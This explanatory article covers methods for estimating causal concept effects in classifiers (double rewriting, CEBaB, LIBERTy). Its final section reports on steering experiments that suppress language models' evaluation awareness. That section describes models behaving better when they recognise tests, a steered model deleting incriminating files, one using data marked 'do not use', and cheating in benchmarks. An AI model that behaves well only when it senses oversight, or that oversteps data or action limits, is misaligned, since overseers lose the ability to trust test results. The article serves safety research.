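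In one test, the attribute was whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not matter to a reward model. One review began with "It" and was full of typing errors, and its reward was −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with "Great" but also corrected the errors, and the reward rose to −5.6. Judging by these two versions, starting with a vowel appears to lower the reward by 2 points. Reber and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite the new version to start with a vowel again. The result began with "It", had no errors and also scored −5.6, so the effect estimated from the two rewrites is 0.

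This is the double-rewrite estimator. Let R be the reward and Re(y, w) the response y after a rewrite that sets the attribute to w. For a response that has the attribute, the estimate is

R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

For a response without the attribute, it is

R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

The average over all responses estimates the effect of the attribute.

To see when the side effects cancel, write W for the attribute, Z for everything that the rewriter never changes, such as the topic, and ξ for everything else that it may change, such as typing errors. Reber and colleagues assume that the reward is a sum, A(W, Z) + B(ξ). For a response that has the attribute, the difference between the two rewrites is then

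[A(1, Z) + B(ξ₂)] − [A(0, Z) + B(ξ₁)]

They also assume that ξ₁ and ξ₂ come from the same distribution, whichever way the rewriter changes the attribute. B(ξ₂) − B(ξ₁) then averages to zero, leaving A(1, Z) − A(0, Z), the effect of the attribute. Under these two assumptions, they prove that the estimator is unbiased and approaches the true effect as the number of responses grows. Comparing a rewrite with the original text has no such guarantee, because the original's typing errors may differ systematically from those in the rewrite.

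The first assumption fails if, for example, the rewriter corrects typing errors and the reward model responds to sentiment only in texts without them. The estimate would then describe the corrected texts, not the originals. The second assumption fails if the rewriter adds text when making a response more helpful and cuts text when making one less helpful. The two rewrites then differ in length, so the estimate includes the effect of length.

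The instruction to the rewriter also helps define the concept, as the choice of labels does for an image generator. Reber and colleagues point out that "more helpful" and "more helpful, providing additional relevant information" can lead to different rewrites, and so different effects.

A perfect rewriter would pass the reversibility check, since the second rewrite would restore the original text. When Reber and colleagues changed the sentiment of responses and then changed it back, the distribution of rewards differed from that of the original responses. Monteiro and colleagues would count this difference as generator error. The double-rewrite estimator doesn't remove the error but includes it on both sides of the comparison.

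In the full vowel test, Reber and colleagues added typing errors only to reviews that started with a vowel. The more errors they added, the more negative the effect appeared, both when they compared the two groups directly and when they compared originals with single rewrites. The double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. They also estimated the effect of length on a sentiment classifier. Across sets of 9,374 reviews, they made long reviews increasingly likely to be positive. The direct comparison followed this correlation closely. The single-rewrite estimate was near zero but drifted downwards, and the double-rewrite estimate remained stable.

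For widely used reward models, the plain comparison gave much larger effects of length than *RATE* did, so part of these models' apparent preference for long answers may come from the evaluation data. One model was designed to reduce another's biases, including its preference for length. The improvement was smaller by the double-rewrite estimate than by the plain comparison.

Nobody knows the true effects for these models. In both tests with a known or expected answer, that answer was close to zero, so an estimator that always returned zero would also have passed. These tests show that rewriting twice can prevent false alarms, but measuring its accuracy for larger effects requires texts with a known, nonzero true effect.

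## How the methods score against known counterfactuals

To test an explanation method on nonzero effects, researchers need pairs of texts that differ in only one concept. CEBaB, the benchmark of restaurant reviews, was the first large collection of such pairs in natural language. Abraham and colleagues took 2,299 reviews from OpenTable and paid crowdworkers to rewrite them as if one aspect of the meal had been different. The collection contains 15,089 texts, including the rewrites.

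Each edit had a goal, such as turning praise of the food into criticism or removing any mention of the food. Five workers then judged what each text conveyed about each aspect and rated the text from one to five stars. For 99% of the edits, a majority judged that the edited aspect had the intended value.

An edit can make the intended change and still change something else. One pair consists of "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!". The labels mark the first as negative about the ambiance and the second as expressing no view of it. But removing a complaint about the ambiance should not turn a one-star review into a five-star review, so the difference between the two sentences mostly reflects a change in overall mood.

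In 176 cases, the collection contains two edits of the same review with the same goal. The ratings of the two versions usually differed by no more than one star. That difference is modest compared with the effect of food, since changing it from negative to positive raises the rating by 1.84 stars on average. The average effect of noise is only 0.72 stars, so a single pair provides little information about that effect.

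The benchmark compares explanations with the classifier's response, not with the human ratings. Changing the service from negative to positive raises the human rating by 0.98 stars but BERT's prediction by 1.42. A correct explanation of BERT would therefore give an effect of 1.42 stars, even though this is larger than the effect of service on human ratings.

### Scoring one estimate

Suppose someone changes the review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" to "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". The table gives invented probabilities from a classifier that predicts the number of stars.

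| | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Edited | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Effect | +0.30 | +0.30 | 0 | −0.30 | −0.30 |

The last row is the individual causal concept effect (ICaCE) of the food on this prediction. An explanation method has to estimate this effect without seeing the edited review. The ICaCE error is the distance between the estimate and the effect, averaged over many pairs of original and edited reviews.

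Abraham and colleagues use three distances. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance between the two lists of numbers. The cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, so it depends only on their directions. The norm difference compares only their lengths as vectors.

A method can score perfectly on one measure and very badly on another. The effect in the table has a length of √(4 × 0.3²) = 0.6. An estimate with the right proportions but half the size has an L2 distance of 0.3, a cosine distance of 0 and a norm difference of 0.3. An estimate of the right size with every sign reversed scores 1.2, 2 and 0 on the same three measures.

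### A simple baseline is hard to beat

The simplest method in the comparison is matching. To estimate how much the classifier's score for a review would change if the food had been bad, matching finds another diner's review with bad food and the same values for ambiance, service and noise. It subtracts the original review's score from the matched review's score. A separate classifier supplies the values of the four aspects.

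The S-Learner also uses these values. It fits a logistic regression that predicts the classifier's output from the four aspects, then compares the predictions before and after changing one aspect. ConceptSHAP divides the credit for a prediction among concept directions. It uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and average a player's contribution over all possible teams.

The table gives the errors for BERT. The random method reports the difference between two random lists of probabilities.

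| Method | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Nullspace projection | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| ConExp | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| CausaLM | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| TCAV | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Random | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Matching was best at estimating the size of an effect and close to best at estimating its direction. TCAV and ConceptSHAP were no better than random at estimating direction. Nullspace projection estimated direction best, with the lowest cosine distance, but its estimates of size were worse than random. Its cosine distance also depended on the model and was 0.58 for RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, but 1.00 for GPT-2.

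The comparison puts the erasing methods at a disadvantage. Nullspace projection and CausaLM can only estimate what happens when an aspect becomes unknown, so they produce the same estimate whether the edited review criticizes the food or doesn't mention it. Matching and the S-Learner use the aspect's new value and the predicted values of all the other aspects.

However, matching is a weaker standard than its rank suggests. A method that always reported an effect of zero would have an L2 distance and a norm difference both equal to the average size of the true effects. CausaLM had this pattern on an LSTM, an older kind of language model, where both errors were 0.76 and the cosine distance was 1.00. On the same model, matching had an L2 distance of 0.86, which is worse than reporting no effect at all would have scored on that measure.

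The likely reason is that a single matched review differs from the original not only in the food but also in length, style and strength of feeling, and the classifier responds to all of these differences. The S-Learner, whose regression averages over many reviews, had an L2 distance of 0.73.

### Rewriting the reviews with a language model

Gat and colleagues had ChatGPT write the missing reviews and compared the results with several kinds of matching. The table gives the average of the three distances over five classifiers and 24 changes, with either one counterfactual per review or the average of ten.

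| Method | One | Ten |
|---|---|---|
| Small model trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT, with three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT, no examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Matching, causal embedding | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Matching, predicted aspects | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Matching, encoder trained to predict stars | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Random review with the new value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Rewriting had roughly half the error of matching. Averaging ten counterfactuals helped every method, which is consistent with much of the error coming from peculiarities of single texts. The benefit peaked at about 20 matches for the causal embedding, because reviews added beyond that were too dissimilar.

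Gat and colleagues trained the causal embedding, a list of numbers for each review, to be similar for a review and its counterfactual and dissimilar when the wrong aspect had changed. When they added the human-written counterfactuals to the reviews the method could select from, its error fell to 0.09. The method could therefore usually pick out a good counterfactual, but the ordinary collection rarely contained one.

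The best method overall was a small model trained on the crowdworkers' edits. This training is useful if human edits are the right standard, but the result also suggests that a method can score well on CEBaB by learning to edit as these workers did.

### Texts written inside a causal model

LIBERTy uses equations instead of a human editor. Toker and colleagues wrote a causal model for each of three prediction tasks: diagnosing a disease from a forum post, judging a job applicant from a personal statement, and predicting violence at work from an interview with a nurse. Each causal model has at least eight variables, some of which affect others.

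To produce a text, a program draws the noise terms and computes the value of each concept. It also picks a template for the text's structure and a persona with details such as hobbies. GPT-4o writes the text from this information, with no randomness in its choice of words. For the counterfactual, the program keeps the noise, template and persona, changes one concept and recomputes everything that depends on it. GPT-4o then writes the whole text again.

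In the data on job applicants, the equation for education is

education = 0.4 × (race + age + gender) + noise

rounded to a whole number from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate). The codes are 2 for white, 1 for ages 33 to 44, 0 for female and 1 for male. Take a white woman of 40 with a noise term of 0.1. Her total is 1.3, so she has a bachelor's degree. If we change her gender, the total rises to 1.7, and the counterfactual applicant has a master's degree. That can in turn change his work experience and certificates.

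Toker and colleagues drew on labour statistics for these links, but they need the equations only to define an exact reference for the effect on a classifier. They do not present the equations as an accurate description of the labour market.

Their first measure, error distance, is the mean of the three distances used for CEBaB. The second, order-faithfulness, checks whether a method rates one change above another only if the first change has the larger true effect. Gat and colleagues had proposed this as a minimum requirement for an explanation.

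In an invented example, a classifier gives probabilities for migraine, sinusitis and influenza. Removing dizziness from a post changes these probabilities by (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), and removing fever changes them by (0.1, 0.1, −0.2). The first change minus the second is (−0.4, 0.1, 0.3). A method estimates the two changes as (−0.06, 0.02, 0.04) and (0.02, 0.04, −0.06), so its estimate of the difference is (−0.08, −0.02, 0.10). Two of the three signs match the true difference, so the order-faithfulness is 2/3, even though all the estimated changes are much too small in magnitude. Guessing the signs at random would give about 1/2.

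### Erasing, rewriting and matching on LIBERTy

On disease detection, Toker and colleagues report an average error distance of 0.65 and an average order-faithfulness of 0.46 for erasing a symptom with LEACE. Rewriting with a language model scored 0.67 and 0.36. The averages cover different sets of classifiers because LEACE needs access to a model's activations, and they ran it on only three of the five. The table lists the scores for each classifier, with error distance first and order-faithfulness second. The last column is for an encoder they fine-tuned to predict the disease.

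| Classifier | LEACE | Rewriting | Matching, fine-tuned encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.62 / 0.42 | 0.63 / 0.47 | 0.18 / 0.86 |
| T5 | 0.46 / 0.55 | 0.54 / 0.48 | 0.31 / 0.78 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.87 / 0.41 | 0.59 / 0.46 | 0.39 / 0.73 |
| Llama-3.1 | – | 0.78 / 0.10 | 0.44 / 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | – | 0.79 / 0.31 | 0.46 / 0.73 |
| Average of the first three | 0.65 / 0.46 | 0.59 / 0.47 | 0.29 / 0.79 |
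| Average of all five | – | 0.67 / 0.36 | 0.36 / 0.75 |

On the three classifiers where both were tested, LEACE and rewriting rank the effects about equally badly, no better than guessing would. Rewriting has a somewhat lower error on average. LEACE has the lower error for DeBERTa and T5 but does much worse for Qwen. Matching beats both methods for every classifier. Generating a counterfactual text, as rewriting does, therefore doesn't guarantee better results than erasure.

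Part of LEACE's poor result comes from the task. Each symptom has three levels, so there are six possible changes, and only two remove the symptom. LEACE's estimate is the same whether a mild headache disappears or becomes strong. Because the disease causes all the symptoms, erasing one can also remove information about the others, as erasing the car removed part of the bicycle. The published scores don't show how much each problem contributes.

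A coarser test is whether a method can rank the symptoms by how much they matter to a classifier overall. Seven symptoms form 21 pairs, and LEACE ordered 14, 12 and 13 of them correctly for DeBERTa, T5 and Qwen. Matching with the fine-tuned encoder ordered 19, 17 and 18 correctly, rewriting 13, 7 and 7, and ConceptSHAP 11, 4 and 6. LEACE did better than rewriting but only slightly better than guessing.

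Across all three datasets and five classifiers, matching with the fine-tuned encoder had an average error of 0.34 and an order-faithfulness of 0.74. Rewriting scored 0.55 and 0.49. Matching on predicted concepts, essentially the baseline from CEBaB, scored 0.45 and 0.69.

The fine-tuned encoder's success is hard to reconcile with the results on CEBaB, where matching with an encoder trained to predict stars did no better than picking a random review. Such an encoder may represent two reviews similarly because they deserve the same rating, which would pull the estimated effects towards zero. The LIBERTy scores show no sign of this problem. Toker and colleagues suggest that training on the task produces more meaningful neighbours, but that does not explain why the method failed on CEBaB.

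The choice of encoder probably helped as well. The method used a version of DeBERTa, and its average error over the three datasets was 0.16 when the classifier being explained was also DeBERTa. When the classifier was GPT-4o, the error was 0.48, not far below the 0.53 for matching on predicted concepts.

### Why rewriting won on CEBaB and lost on LIBERTy

According to Toker and colleagues, rewriting did well on CEBaB because language models and crowdworkers both change a short text as little as possible. Both leave the ambiance alone when they change the food, and CEBaB's causal graph contains no link between the two. In LIBERTy, the reference counterfactual follows the causal equations, so changing a female applicant into a man may also give him a master's degree. A language model rewriting the text can't infer that second change because it doesn't have the equations.

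A third benchmark supports part of this account. Gat and colleagues had GPT-4 edit tweets to sound as if a person of a different age, gender or occupation had written them, and used the edited tweets as references. Rewriting with ChatGPT had an average error of 0.39, while every matching method had an error of at least 0.59. So rewriting did best in both benchmarks whose references were edits. The texts in both were also short, so the comparison doesn't show whether the edited references or the short texts explain the result.

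Missing consequences cannot be the whole explanation. In the disease data, only light sensitivity and nasal congestion affect another symptom, so for most changes a minimal edit has the right content. Yet rewriting did worst on this dataset. Its error was lower for the nurses (0.47) and the job applicants (0.52), where changes have many more consequences.

Another possible cause is that GPT-4o wrote the original posts and the reference counterfactuals, but Gemini did the rewriting. GPT-4o repeats stock phrases. In one pair, it describes a mild headache as "a gentle but persistent discomfort" both times. A matched post may contain the same phrase, while Gemini would use its own. A classifier trained on GPT-4o's posts could respond to that difference. But Llama and GPT-4o had no such training, and rewriting did even worse for them.

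Llama's order-faithfulness of 0.10 is also far below what guessing would produce. Perhaps the small edits often left its diagnosis unchanged, which would make the estimated effects zero. Two estimates of zero are tied, so they can't match a reference in which one effect is larger than the other.

Rewriting each text twice, as Reber and colleagues do, would at least give both texts in the comparison Gemini's style, but Toker and colleagues did not include this method. They did compare four prompts on the job applicants. The prompt they used for all other experiments, which names the confounders and mediators, had an error of 0.57 and an order-faithfulness of 0.54. A prompt that listed all the concepts without their causal roles did better, with 0.54 and 0.58, but the difference is too small to change the ranking of the methods.

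Gat and colleagues prove that a hidden confounder can reverse the order of two effects for any method that uses only observed data. They also prove that explanations based on approximate counterfactuals are always order-faithful, provided that the classifier's average prediction for those counterfactuals equals its average prediction under the intervention. LIBERTy's rewritten texts show that a plausible edit can fail this condition badly.

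### What the two benchmarks can establish

A good score on CEBaB means that a method predicts how a classifier responds when people rewrite reviews, which is useful if the classifier will be used on human writing. A good score does not establish that the method recovers what the same diner would have written if the evening had gone differently, because the crowdworkers who rewrote the reviews were not at the restaurant and had to imagine the change.

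LIBERTy's references are exact only for the process that Toker and colleagues built, which includes GPT-4o's writing habits. In the interview where changing the nurse's gender also moves the nurse to intensive care, GPT-4o calls the man "James" throughout but the woman just "Nurse". If a classifier responds to the missing name, the reference includes this response in the effect of gender.

Thirteen annotators checked samples of the texts. They found 94.2% of the intended concept values, but only 84.7% in the personal statements. When asked whether two texts could be an original and its counterfactual, they gave an average rating of 4.44 out of 5. The texts are therefore mostly believable, though some effects in the data on job applicants may reflect concept changes that don't appear in the text.

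References of this kind can also measure a classifier's behaviour without any explanation method. Toker and colleagues added up the absolute changes in the class probabilities and found that GPT-4o and Llama generally responded less to race, gender and age than the fine-tuned models. They suspect safety training after the main training phase is responsible.

The detailed results give this explanation limited support. In the interviews with nurses, Llama's response was between 0.21 and 0.23 for all seven concepts, including seniority and type of licence, so it was insensitive to all of them. GPT-4o's response to race was 0.72, the highest of the five models. But race also affects the department in these equations, and GPT-4o's response to department was 1.20. Since LIBERTy measures total effects, the figure for race could come largely from the effect of race on department.

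### Later methods and tests with images

In both benchmarks, researchers know all the relevant concepts in advance. *MCCE* (2024), a later method that uses the ICaCE error as its measure, allows for concepts that have no labels. Like the S-Learner, it relies on a simple model of the classifier. It assumes that the classifier's scores, before conversion to probabilities, are a weighted sum of the complete set of concepts. That assumption can fail, as in the sign example, where the output was a product of two numbers.

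The first image tests with known answers used a rougher reference. Kim and colleagues trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into them. They varied how often the caption matched the photograph, so that some networks could rely on the caption and others could not. To find out how much each network relied on the captions, they removed them and measured its accuracy. This is a real intervention on the input, but it gives one figure for a whole network rather than an effect for each picture.

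For CaCE, Goyal and colleagues used pictures of bars drawn by a program and pictures with objects pasted in. These are closer to LIBERTy, since the researchers can produce both versions of each picture, but they are far simpler than LIBERTy's texts, and no concept in them affects another.

Researchers can also use generated images to test explanations of ordinary photographs. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (2026) proposes removing a concept from the images of a class with an image-editing model and checking how the concept's measured importance changes. If the editor removes the stripes from pictures of zebras, a sound method should rate "striped" as less important. The test depends on the editor leaving the rest of the animal unchanged, and LIBERTy showed the same difficulty with edited text.

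*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) tests networks that have named concepts built into them, using a simulated racing car and photographs of birds. In the racing task, it measures how much of the effect on the output passes through the active concept. The share was 89.8% with one design, CCW-Net, and 33.1% with an earlier design, CW-Net, which is about what an even split among the three concepts would give. Both networks identified the concepts with at least 90% accuracy, so that accuracy was almost no help in detecting the difference.

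## Suppressing a language model's sense of being tested

Toker and colleagues could score LEACE because their program had produced the correct counterfactual texts. Developers of language models now make similar edits where no such texts exist, and the results of these edits affect how much they can trust a safety test.

Before releasing a model, developers place it in invented situations where it could do harm, such as a company mailbox where it could delete evidence against itself. Current models often recognize these situations as tests and say so in their answers. If a model leaves the evidence alone only because it recognized the test, it might delete evidence at a real company. To find out, developers look for directions in activation space that represent this recognition, which they call evaluation awareness. They then push the activations in the opposite direction and run the test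 again.

### The quantity wanted and the quantity measured

For a given scenario, the developer wants to know

P(harmful action | do(the model takes the scenario for real use))

and the experiment gives

P(harmful action | activations shifted by −λv at every token)

where v is the direction for "test" and λ is the strength of the push.

Comparing answers that mention a test with answers that don't would give only the conditional contrast. An implausible scenario might prompt the model both to mention a test and to refuse, even if neither depends on the other.

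The counterfactual input would be a scenario with the same opportunity for harm but without the clues that it is a test. Suppression leaves those clues in the text and is meant to block their usual effect.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5

A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes a suppression experiment with 14 directions. Ten were features from a sparse autoencoder, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". Each of the other four was the difference between the activations for two short prompts, for example one about an AI undergoing testing and one about an AI having a conversation with a user.

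Anthropic tuned the strength of the push by hand, looking for the largest visible effect that did not seriously degrade the answers. It excluded garbled answers from the analysis. The table compares the results with the behaviour of the older Claude Sonnet 4. The honeypots are synthetic scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave.

| Test | Mentions a test, unedited | Harmful actions, unedited | Harmful actions, suppressed | Claude Sonnet 4 |
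|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots, 100 prompts | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on direction | about 11% |
| Research sabotage, 50 prompts | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

On the honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention testing less often. Most directions left the rate of harmful actions at zero or raised it to between 1% and 5%. Ten random autoencoder features, scaled to the same length as the chosen features, reduced the mentions less and produced no harmful actions. This is good evidence that a strong push in an arbitrary direction does not cause the misbehaviour. The comparison is less exact for the four prompt differences, because Anthropic did not give them a standard length.

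The figure of 8% to 9% is the highest of 14 results, so chance has probably inflated it. If every direction truly raised the rate to 4%, and each was tested on 100 prompts with independent results, the highest of the 14 would still reach 8% or more about half the time.

The unedited model took no harmful actions in these tests, so suppressing its sense of being tested could not lower the rate of harmful actions. The tests therefore could not reveal cases where that sense makes a model behave worse.

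Anthropic also edited an earlier training snapshot, which mentioned tests less often and occasionally misbehaved without any edit. The edits affected this snapshot more strongly, and with some directions suppressed, it misbehaved on the honeypots more often than Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic concludes that evaluation awareness probably accounts for some, but not all, of the improvement during training.

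In a further experiment, another AI model ran 50 longer, multi-turn scenarios. Suppressing some directions increased bad behaviour clearly more than suppressing random features did. The edited model mostly went along with harmful instructions and did not pursue harmful aims of its own. In one run it trained a classifier on user data marked "do not use", while stating that this violated the policy. None of these edits made the model behave worse overall than Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1.

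Editing a direction can also change a model's behaviour even when that direction normally has little effect on it. Anthropic therefore checked whether four of the features predicted how the earlier snapshot behaved without edits, using 1,000 answers to the honeypots. Among answers that did not mention a test, the features separated harmful answers from harmless ones only weakly, though better than chance.

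Overall, Anthropic thinks the model's good behaviour is "partially conditioned on evaluation awareness". It adds that this doesn't have to involve strategic deception, since recognizing a test might remind the model of its ethical principles.

### Later Claude models

Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.5 and then on Claude Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.6 system card, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. A thread in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* reproduces a more detailed passage from an Anthropic card, probably the same one. Only one direction, the difference between testing and conversation, had a moderate effect in the longer scenarios. The other directions and the random controls had much smaller effects. With that direction suppressed, the model misbehaved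 more than the unedited Opus 4.5 but less than the unedited Sonnet 4.5.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish tests from real use, but that evaluation awareness had so far shown "only modest behavioral effects".

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, relies on reading activations to assess how reliable its alignment tests are. A natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into words, described a simulated emotional support conversation as a graded exercise, although the text never mentioned grading. The model behaved well in that conversation. In other transcripts, the descriptions indicated that the model considered its surroundings fake, and it took an unauthorized action anyway. The sense of being tested can therefore accompany bad behaviour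 as well as good. Anthropic applied this method to transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged as concerning, so the results don't show how common either pattern is.

The score in the next card comes closer to a claim about effects. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) says that Anthropic gave 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 a high score for evaluation awareness, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. A transcript gets a high score only if a judge model connects the internal readouts to a concrete choice. cheema objects that the score doesn't measure the size or direction of the change in behaviour. The objection is sound, because the judge only interprets a single run, and nobody changes the model's belief to see what it would have done otherwise.

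### What the edit may change besides the sense of being tested

The rate measured under suppression reflects the causal effect only if the three assumptions about erasure hold. The first is that the edit changes nothing else. Anthropic acknowledges that a direction might combine evaluation awareness with a tendency towards ethical behaviour, but considers this less likely because the paired prompts do not mention good or bad conduct and the features do not appear to encode ethics.

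However, suppressing a direction can distort the result even if the direction has no ethical content. Alertness to fake or suspicious material would also help a model detect a forged invoice in real use. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Anthropic raises a similar possibility for Opus 4.6, that the model may recognize misuse partly by considering whether a situation is a test, and would do so outside tests too. If so, suppression would remove a protection that the model keeps in real use, and the measured rate would be too high. Researchers could investigate this by checking whether the same direction is active during real attempts at misuse.

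As in the car example, random directions can't rule out a correlated feature as the cause, because they hardly affect it. One such feature may be sycophancy. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that pushing GPT-OSS-20b's activations along sycophancy-related features raised evaluation awareness about as much as pushing them along scheming-related features. The directions may overlap, or a stronger tendency to please may make the model more attentive to signs of a test.

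Suppression can also remove too little. thezvi reports that in Opus 4.6 it reduced remarks about testing but, at least by some measures, had little impact on unspoken awareness of it. The measured rate of misbehaviour could then be too low. Since the two errors are in opposite directions, the result is neither an upper nor a lower bound on misbehaviour in real use.

### Whether the edited state resembles real use

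The edited activations should also match those the model would compute in a convincing version of the scenario. Mishra and colleagues proved that prompts almost never reproduce a steered activation exactly. They mention Anthropic's experiment and warn that steered behaviour does not show what prompts can make a model do. But the match need not be exact, so the transcripts are more informative than the theorem.

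In one honeypot, Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally refused to delete incriminating files, without mentioning a test. After an edit suppressed the difference between testing and conversation, it deleted them. This suggests that unspoken awareness of being tested may have contributed to the refusal. But the edited model did not reason aloud about the deletion, which Anthropic says is unusual when an unedited model misbehaves. Anthropic suggests that the edit may have led the model to take every available action without considering the ethics, or may have degraded its reasoning. Either would make the deletion poor evidence of how the model would behave at a real company.

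The remaining assumption is that a model with no sense of being tested treats the situation as real use. As with occupation, "not a test" needs a specific alternative. The prompt pair contrasts testing with a conversation, but as Anthropic notes, the honeypots contain only an automated message with instructions, with no user conversation. Pushing towards "conversation" may therefore move the model towards a situation that is neither the test nor the real task. No value of the strength λ marks the point where the model starts to treat the scenario as real, and Anthropic chose λ partly for the size of its effect.

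A suppression result is also harder to interpret when the model rarely showed awareness of testing to begin with. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) edited Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, whose answers contained words about testing only 0.8% of the time. Suppressing the direction left the model's self-preservation score nearly unchanged. Pushing the model toward awareness instead raised the rate of such words to 5.2% and lowered the score from 56.7% to 39.9%. The suppression result could mean that awareness had not distorted the original score, or that there was little awareness to remove. The opposite push shows that adding awareness along the same direction can change the score substantially.

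### Changing the prompt instead

Researchers can also intervene by adding a sentence to the prompt, without editing activations. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a scenario that invites cheating and told the model that it was in a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This intervention on the input measures the effect of telling the model about a test, although peralice ran it in a single environment and calls the findings tentative. The 34% rate without the added line may differ from the rate in real use, because the model may already have suspected a test.

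*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how agents, models that carry out long tasks, respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in real use. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable situations in real use, the opposite of what developers usually fear. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its success rate. Telling it what the test was for had a large effect, positive or negative depending on whether the stated objective was correct.

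The sentence that peralice added also hinted at the objective by saying that the benchmark measured behaviour. This hint may help explain why the sentence had such a large effect on Fable 5.2, though the models and tasks were different. If behaviour depends on the supposed objective, "this is a test" is too coarse a concept. A single direction would combine tests of honesty, skill and obedience, which may affect behaviour in different ways.

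A model trained for the purpose can help check what steering does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) trained a model to output a special marker when it recognizes a test, instead of saying so in words. The marker's frequency tracked how often the original model had recognized tests. Telling the model in the system prompt that it was being evaluated made the marker substantially more frequent on most datasets, and steering the activations could make it more or less frequent.

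Both methods therefore affect whatever triggers the marker. But steering could suppress the marker without removing the model's recognition that it is being tested, just as it can suppress a remark. The marker also isn't a change in conduct. To test whether suppression gives an accurate causal estimate, researchers need a model with a known difference in behaviour between tests and deployment. They can then compare its behaviour under suppression with its behaviour in deployment.

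### Tests that pass for real use

A better estimate would come from scenarios the model cannot distinguish from real use, since these supply the missing input. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* takes real conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying details, and has the new model continue them. The text is genuine except for what the new model writes. But ordinary conversations seldom offer an opportunity for serious harm. If one conversation in 100,000 did, a replay of a million would contain only about ten.

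Invented scenarios can concentrate on such opportunities, but they have to be convincing. Ivanov reports making a set of alignment tests, called LURE, indistinguishable from production data. Checking this claim requires real data for comparison. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that measures of evaluation awareness also need deployment data to validate them, whether they use remarks about testing or classifiers trained on activations. OpenAI notes that outside evaluators generally can't obtain such data, because users' conversations are private.

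Developers who have real conversations could also use them to test the suppression. In conversations that the model already takes for real use, removing the sense of being tested should change almost nothing. If harmful answers become more common there too, the edit is affecting something else, and the developer can't attribute the whole increase on the honeypots to evaluation awareness.
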